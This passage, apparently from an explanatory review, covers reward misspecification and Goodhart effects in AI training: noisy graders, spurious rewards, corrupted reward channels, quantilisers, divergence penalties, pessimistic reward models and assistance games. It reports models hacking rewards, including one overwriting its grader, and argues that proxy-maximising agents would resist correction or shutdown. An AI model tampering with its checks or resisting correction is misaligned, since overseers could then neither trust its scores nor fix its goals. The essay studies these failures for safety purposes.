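The grader that failed English answers had a false negative rate of nearly 100% at the start, but it only delayed learning, because a correct answer in another language still scored higher than every wrong one. In the "python" case, a correct answer never scored below a wrong one, so perfect arithmetic remained among the best policies by V. Nonsense containing the right word was also among them, and training reached it first. Once every answer in a group passes, the scores are equal and GRPO gets no further training signal from them.

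To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues take the model's answers from before training and compare the true scores of those containing a given phrase with the average for the same question. If a phrase is common and comes with worse answers, rewarding it makes such answers more frequent and accuracy collapses. If it comes with better answers, accuracy rises for a while and then stalls. A rare phrase that comes with worse answers usually disappears, because the correct part of the reward steers the model away from the phrase before the model can exploit the error.

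A grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to the final results. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors push the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Real graders make both kinds of mistake. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based grader failed 10.4% of good answers on MATH-500 and passed no bad ones. A language model acting as grader failed 16.2% of good answers and passed 33.6% of bad ones, an error that the model being trained could exploit. In another study, a model trained against such a grader learned to write little more than the words "Thought Process:", which made up 94.26% of its outputs. In a third, five of ten training runs on maths problems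 collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted.

Some systematic false positives do little harm. Incomplete tests for a set of programming problems raised one model's training reward by 8.37 points, but its accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and it had found no general trick for getting bad code past the tests.

### Learning from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that a coin-toss reward produced large gains, although such a reward has a J of zero and so should teach a model nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, with five different rewards.

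| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a contest whose questions were newer than the Qwen model, even that model gained at most 4.5 points from any reward other than the correct one.

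Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This shift can't be the whole explanation, because at those accuracy rates a rise from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points to overall accuracy, and even a rise to 100% would add only 11.5.

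A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which can strengthen the model's existing habits even when the reward contains no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's output, or how widely it spreads its choices.

Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word or nearly so when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this explanation on newly generated calculations. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, while random and wrong rewards left the model near its starting level or gave small, unstable gains.

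*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the effect depends on the starting model and the prompt. Training with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the strings. The mechanism is disputed, but none of these accounts attributes the gains to information in the reward. The coin-toss result is therefore weak evidence that models can learn from bad graders, and stronger evidence that a rising benchmark score doesn't prove the reward was good.

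### Wrong answer keys

Shao and colleagues' result for wrong answers had a simpler flaw, which was that some of those answers were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were equivalent to the key but written in a different form. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 models and manual checks to clean the whole set, removing 16.4% of it.

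Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained only on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. The gap in Shao and colleagues' experiment was 5.0 points. The model still ended above its starting level when it had one attempt per problem, and it did about as well as when it was rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so "destructive" is too strong a word for this result. The word better fits another experiment, in which the answer key consisted of random whole numbers and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level.

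A wrong answer key does more harm than grading by coin toss because its error is the same every time. The right answer always fails and one particular wrong answer always passes, so J is negative for that question. Shao and colleagues took the wrong answers from the model's own output, so the model was already inclined to make those mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi nevertheless class wrong answer keys among the errors that a model can't exploit. That is reasonable if "exploit" means finding a general trick, since learning the wrong answer to one question earns no reward on the next. The damage therefore grows with the share of wrong keys, and a small share doesn't ruin the outcome. Across five maths benchmarks, Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%. With half the keys wrong, none of the improved training methods they tried did much better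 than plain GRPO. One of those methods was a correction from Cai and colleagues, which assumes that errors are independent of the question.

Their most practical test used real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models scored 5% to 12% lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

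These studies seem to conflict mostly because "noise" means something different in each. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, Zhu and Kang used answer keys that favoured specific mistakes, and Egashira and colleagues built in loopholes that worked on every question. Differences in training budget, KL penalties and test contamination explain some of the rest. Llama's early collapse remains unexplained, and of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so nobody knows how far the reassuring results extend to other models.

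### The corrupted reward channel

An agent that moves around can go to places where its sensors fail. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, which differs from the true reward in corrupt states.

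They first prove that without further assumptions no agent can do well. Every environment has a mirror image in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same readings. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards over t steps in the two environments add up to t, so the more it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot, for instance, can't rule out that showers are truly valuable and that its reward for baking cakes is the corrupt one.

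Everitt and colleagues remedy this by limiting the number of corrupt states and assuming an easy environment, in which the agent can travel anywhere, stay where it likes and find plenty of states with high true rewards. They don't assume that the observed reward is always within some small distance of the true one, which is the condition for the 2e bound, because all their examples violate that condition.

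Two corrupt states, where the measured utility differs from the true utility, can be enough to cause nearly the highest possible regret. Suppose 100 states have readings of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. 98 of the readings are exactly right, but the lowest and highest are swapped, so the state that reads 1 is worth 0.01 and the state that reads 0.01 is worth 1. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that reads 1 and loses 0.99 at every step, although the average error is only about 0.02.

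Here the agent's choice determines which error it gets, so the errors don't cancel out as it revisits each state, as errors of the same average size would if they fell at random on each reading. Errors in the measured utility matter little only if the optimiser can't select for them.

Guarantees are possible again if the agent can learn about a state without being in it. The robot might hear from a supervisor in the kitchen that showers are worth little, or learn it from stories. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. Suppose at most q states corrupt what the agent observes from them. The agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, which means at least three when one state is corrupt. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be false, so the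 majority must be right.

This works for a broken sensor, which distorts everything the agent sees from one place, but not if the supervisor, the stories and the sensor are all wrong in the same way. Language models that grade answers come close to having this problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

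Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among states with high readings, if truly good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

### Why an agent repairs its gauge but not its goal

The guarantee for decoupled feedback covers only an agent that maximises the true reward and treats readings as evidence about it. An agent that maximises the observed reward may have the same evidence that the shower reading is false, but it still has a reason to stand in the shower, because the reading is highest there.

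A small example shows how differently the two agents value a better gauge. One of two boxes contains something worth 1 and the other is empty. A gauge reads 1 for one box and 0 for the other, and is right 80% of the time. An agent that pursues U opens the box with the higher reading and gets 0.8 on average. A repair that made the gauge 95% accurate would raise that average by 0.15, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.15 for it.

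An agent whose goal is the gauge reading itself already gets 1 every time, so it wouldn't give up even a tiny amount for the repair. If the gauge sometimes read 0 for both boxes, this agent would gain by jamming the needle at 1, whereas the first agent would lose information by doing so.

In the example with 100 states, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues the true reward can do as badly as one that pursues the measured reward, because it can't tell from its observations which readings are false. It does better only once it has independent evidence.

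Language models can behave like the second agent when training allows it. In one coding experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In this kind of setup, early attempts at tampering tend to fail, and the model returns to honest solutions for a while before it tampers successfully. A check during that period could therefore be falsely reassuring. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the model can learn to tamper without forming a plan about its grader.

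The same reasoning applies to changing the objective. Suppose an engineer offers to replace V with U in the car that stopped in the street. The corrected car would make the smooth trip, which has a lower V than the standstill. The car chooses by V, so if it could predict this result, it would have a reason to avoid the change. Better sensors and more experience would only make that prediction more accurate.

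## What this implies for specifying an objective

If an objective's largest error is small, the 2e bound limits the regret however hard the optimiser searches, but designers can rarely prove that the largest error is small. They can instead limit the search, keep the optimiser near outcomes where the objective is accurate, make it treat the objective as uncertain, or look for the worst errors before the optimiser finds them. All of these remedies have drawbacks, usually the loss of some of the gain expected from optimisation.

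### Limiting the pressure

A long search finds the rare outcomes that V overrates most, so one remedy is to search less. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, formalised this idea as the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a trustworthy person doing the job would take each action. It ranks the actions by V and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probabilities proportional to those in D. With q = 1, it imitates D. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimiser limited to actions with positive probability under D.

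Taylor's guarantee has a short proof. Scaling up the top fraction so that its probabilities add up to 1 multiplies each of them by at most 1/q, and all other actions get a probability of zero. The quantiliser's probability Q(a) of taking an action a is therefore at most D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and h is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)h(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

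The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under D. Suppose a school hires a teacher at random from the top 1% of applicants, ranked by their pupils' test scores, so that q = 0.01. If one applicant in a thousand has rigged the tests, the chance of hiring a cheat is at most 0.001/0.01, or one in ten.

V doesn't appear in the proof, so the limit holds however wrong V is. But a one-in-ten chance is a hundred times the base rate, and it would be unacceptable if the harm were catastrophic.

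Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit, since it makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under D. A quantiliser achieves a higher average V under the same limit. If V is standard normal under D, the best of 100 samples averages 2.51, while a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm does better.

The rare flaw from the earlier example shows how the choice of q affects the outcome. True utility is standard normal, and V is correct except that it adds 10 to one option in 10,000.

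| q | Share of picks that are flawed | Average U, perfect objective | Average U, rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.0003 | 33% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.0001 | nearly 100% | 4.0 | 0 |

The best q here is about 0.001, and a designer could find it without knowing where the flaw is. If the average size of the error under D is at most k, then by the proof above the average error at the quantiliser's choice is at most k/q. The quantiliser's average U is therefore at least its average V minus k/q. The average error here is 0.001, and the q that maximises this lower bound is also about 0.001.

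### A larger set of acceptable objectives

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this kind of softer optimisation makes more objectives good enough to use. A maximiser is safe if the error in its objective is small for every action, but a quantiliser only needs the average error over ordinary actions to be small compared with q, and designers can estimate that average from data. Gillen hopes that an objective for a single task would then be enough, without a description of everything else people value, because the agent would avoid outcomes far from those it had learned about.

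He proposes setting q from a proven limit on the average error, but such limits are often loose. In one example he cites, the proven limit on a digit classifier's error was about 16%, while the estimated error was 1.8%. If a designer in the rare-flaw example could prove only that the average error was below 0.01, a q of about 0.025 would give the best guarantee. The average U would then be 2.3 instead of 3.1.

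Softer optimisation also achieves less when the objective is right. With a perfect objective, a search of a million options averages 4.9, and a 0.01-quantiliser averages 2.7. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises this objection for language models. A model that imitates a good person is unlikely to take over the world, but it is also unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, and lowering q makes both more likely. Quantilising with q = 0.001 also takes about 1,000 samples per answer, which is equivalent to halving the set of options only about ten times, so a larger model might be a better use of the computing power.

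A commenter replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, and that the greater worry is an unsafe base distribution. For example, a language model asked to write as a brilliant and good person might portray someone who only claims to be good. Gillen expects people to be tempted to bypass a limit that makes their system less capable.

### Where the guarantee fails

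The guarantee covers one choice at a time, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.01 under D. A person would do all five about once in ten billion attempts. An agent that quantilises each action separately with q = 0.01 may do them every time. If it quantilises over whole plans, the probability of disaster is at most one in a hundred million, but sampling and ranking whole plans is much harder.

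The average harm under D may also be hard to measure. If one action in ten million does harm worth a million, the average harm is 0.1, but a thousand demonstrations would almost certainly not include that action. The limit for q = 0.01 would then be 10, but the designers would believe it was zero.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if V also leaves out benefits. Suppose 99 in 100 ordinary actions bring an unmeasured benefit of 1, and the other does unmeasured harm of 99. These effects average out to zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the harmful actions score highest by V, a 0.01-quantiliser takes only those actions and does 99 of harm every time.

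Carey proves that if hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* puts fully general, autonomous tasks in the second case because their effects can spread so far.

Carey also ran three experiments with deliberately poor objectives. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and the ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers had higher true scores than the ordinary agents in all three tasks, but only the robot quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, a driving problem and a pinball game, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments therefore support avoiding full optimisation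 more than they support quantilising.

### Staying where the objective is accurate

A quantiliser limits the factor by which any action can become more likely. The usual KL penalty limits only an average of that factor's logarithm, so it can fail when scores have heavy tails. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes an intermediate limit, based on a definition of a reasonable proxy.

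One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy reward is called correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

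The penalty they propose uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ π(s, a) × (π(s, a)/π₀(s, a)) − 1,

where π(s, a) and π₀(s, a) are the shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend taking action a in state s. It is the average factor by which the new policy's behaviour has become more common, minus 1.

We can see why this limits the damage by rescaling the true reward u and the proxy v so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.

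- The proxy splits into two parts, v = ru + √(1 − r²) × z, where z has standard deviation 1 and no correlation with u.
- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of z by at most √χ².
- Any further rise in v must come from u, so the rise in u is at least (rise in v − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The rare flaw illustrates this limit. V and U have a correlation of 0.995, so V looks nearly perfect on ordinary options. A policy that picks only flawed options raises the proxy by 9.95 standard deviations. The policy's χ² is about 10,000, so the penalty term is also 9.95. The guaranteed gain in true reward is therefore zero, and the actual gain is also zero.

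The χ² penalty is also large for the heavy-tailed exploits that a KL penalty can miss. χ² is about 25,000 for the earlier policy that produced an extreme output once in 200 runs, and about 25 million for the one that did so once in 200,000. χ² grows as the exploit becomes more extreme, whereas the KL divergence shrinks.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing both how often policies reach each state and which actions they choose there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each moment chose nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

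The table gives the true reward in five tasks, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on shares of time | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
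| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the χ² penalty did better in every task, though only slightly for the chatbot. In the pandemic simulation, training with the χ² penalty gained only about a ninth as much as training on the true reward, because the penalty kept the policy near a mediocre base policy.

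These results are somewhat optimistic because the table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who has only the proxy can't identify that strength. In theory, the strength should be based on r, but estimating r requires true rewards for a sample of ordinary behaviour. If the sample misses a rare flaw, the correlation looks perfect and the penalty strength based on it is zero.

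### Lower scores where the reward model is unsure

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar outputs alike, whether or not V scores them accurately. Pessimistic reward models instead lower the score only where it appears unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, gives the general form as the predicted reward minus λ times an uncertainty score, where a larger λ means more caution.

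One way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining such models are special cases of one formula,

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a model's score and a smaller β means more caution. A very large β gives the average score and a very small one gives the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β).

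Suppose eight models score an answer at 10 and two score it at 0. The average is 8 and the variance is 16. With β = 2, the full formula gives 3.2 and the shortcut for normal scores gives 4. With β = 0.5, they give 0.8 and −8, so the shortcut can fall below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small groups of models, because five models are too few to estimate more than the average and a rough variance.

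The paper presents the formula as removing the need to tune λ, since β is already the weight of the KL penalty. But it acknowledges that caution about the reward and distance from the original policy are separate matters, and that it uses one number for both to keep things simple. It contains no experiments.

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. If all ten models overrate long answers equally, their scores agree and the penalty is zero. Other recent methods measure uncertainty differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises outputs whose internal features vary in ways that were rare in the fine-tuning data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines the reward model's own uncertainty with uncertainty about what people prefer.

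Yu, Wu and Block (2026) observe in *From Curiosity to Caution* that good answers are easy to collect, but nobody can list every way to fool a reward model. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward model's score. They test this with best-of-N on a language model with 3 billion parameters, after training the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

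Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large N. But in two of the three tests, picking the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than using the reward model with the penalty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from relying less on a poor reward model. The method would also reject an excellent answer if it was unusual enough, which limits its use for tasks where people want something new.

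### Why doubt alone changes nothing

Another remedy is to tell the agent that its objective V may be wrong. Stuart Armstrong shows in *All I know is Goodhart* that this has no effect if the agent considers errors in either direction equally likely, meaning that it gives each possible error function E the same probability as −E. The errors then average to zero, so the expected true utility of any policy is its value under V. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore makes the same choice as it would if it were certain of V.

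For example, the car described earlier scores a standstill at 9.0. If it instead assigns equal probability to true scores of 5 and 13, the expected score is still 9.0, so the car still stops in the street.

Smith and Winkler's recommended adjustment for the optimizer's curse does change expectations, because it doesn't rely on Armstrong's assumption. If true utilities cluster around some ordinary value, an unusually high score is more likely to be too high than too low, even when the errors are symmetric around each true value. Lowering uncertain scores, as a pessimistic reward model does, likewise needs a justification. Hahami and colleagues derive a second version of their formula, with the signs reversed, that raises uncertain scores.

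Armstrong suggests one thing that designers already know about the direction of the error, which is that maximising V would be worse than some ordinary policy. Let m be the policy that maximises V and d the ordinary one. If U(d) > U(m), then

E(m) − E(d) > V(m) − V(d) ≥ 0,

so V must overrate m by more than it overrates d. For the car, a standstill beats the smooth trip by 0.9 according to V, so V must overrate it by more than 0.9 relative to the smooth trip. The errors are no longer symmetric, so the agent no longer simply maximises V.

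A commenter pointed out that this information concerns only one policy. Unless the agent knows that similar policies have similar errors, it can switch to another bad policy with nearly as high a score. For example, the car might creep along the street at walking pace instead of stopping. The agent therefore needs to know roughly which kinds of outcome V overrates, and finding that out is most of the work.

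### Deferring to people

Even symmetric doubt matters if the agent can learn more before it acts, as it can in an assistance game. The agent's goal in such a game is to maximise a person's utility function, which it doesn't know, and it treats what the person does as evidence. Stuart Russell and his research centre at Berkeley developed this approach. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park on Saturdays. When the park is on fire and their mother blocks the door, the robot concludes that she doesn't want them to go.

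An agent like this has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose its plan is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. The agent can act at once or let a person decide, and the person judges the plan correctly 95% of the time.

| p | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
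| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The agent defers to the person only while its confidence in its plan is lower than the person's reliability. If the person never made mistakes, asking would always be worthwhile unless the agent was already certain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an agent could first learn everything it can from people and then stop deferring to them. This would be harmless if it had learned the right utility function. But suppose a fault in its learning method leaves it believing that people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It would ask them for the colour, resist being switched off and make the paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that the agent needn't be certain before it stops asking. It stops when more evidence isn't worth gathering, and it may foresee this and protect itself beforehand.

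Russell replied that an agent can be certain of something so wrong only if its designers gave the truth zero probability at the start. He also argued that maximising an objective only 0.1% off would still give people at least 99.9% of the possible utility, far more than they could achieve unaided. However, this defines the size of the error by its effect on the outcome, so the loss is small by definition. An error of 0.1% in the weights or in the training data could cause a much larger loss, and Yudkowsky expects the learned objective to end up far from what people value.

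The disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that no further evidence would correct. Results on inferring rewards from behaviour suggest it could, since even unlimited data on what people do may fit two opposite rewards. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the agent consider a wider range of utility functions and models of people, but the agent will then need more evidence before it can do anything useful. Assistance games therefore delay the harm from a wrong objective and give people time to notice it, but they don't guarantee that the agent will accept a correction later.

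### Testing for the largest error

Because an optimiser selects for outcomes that V overrates, testers should search for outcomes that score highly and then judge whether they are good. In the rare-flaw example, a person who judges random options must judge about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a flawed one. If a computer scores 30,000 options and the person judges only the highest-scoring one, the chance of finding a flawed one is also about 95%.

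The search has to be at least as strong as the one the finished system will perform. If a flaw affects one option in a million, a test that searches 10,000 options has a 1% chance of including it, while a system that searches a million options has a 63% chance. When a test finds a flaw, the designers can correct V and search again. The next search should use new options, because the correction may fix the examples they found but not similar ones.

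Testers can catch a sign error by changing one consideration at a time and checking that the score moves in the right direction, including for considerations that ordinary cases never involve. They need to repeat this on the finished system, since the error at OpenAI came from a later change to working code. They can find the weights they most need to get right, such as the weight the car gives to clearance, by varying each one and watching for abrupt changes in what the system chooses.

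Omissions are harder to find because V contains no trace of them. Testers can compare the optimised outcome with the present one and ask what else has changed. In the example with happiness and beauty, they would notice that the beauty had gone. People who had no part in writing V can help, since they are less likely to have forgotten the same things.

Because some errors will survive every test, designers also need to keep the objective correctable. They can release a system to a few users first, keep the previous version and give somebody outside the system the power to stop it. The system mustn't control whether it is stopped, because an agent that pursues V has a reason to prevent changes to V. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update and return to an earlier version, but some users had already received bad advice. Correction works only for harm that people can notice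 and undo, so irreversible actions call for much stricter limits than a chatbot's tone.

### What no test can establish

No finite set of tests can prove that the uniform error is small. For any outcomes that testers have checked, there is a utility function that agrees with V on all of them and gives the opposite ranking elsewhere. Ruling out such a function requires an assumption, such as that people's values change only gradually between similar outcomes, and the tests can't confirm that assumption for outcomes nobody has checked.

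Tests also compare V with somebody's judgement of U rather than with U itself. A bad outcome that looks good to the testers passes, and a stronger optimiser is better at finding such outcomes. Adding testers doesn't help if the outcome looks good to all of them. Testing also can't show whether V scores outcomes correctly when people have no settled view of them.
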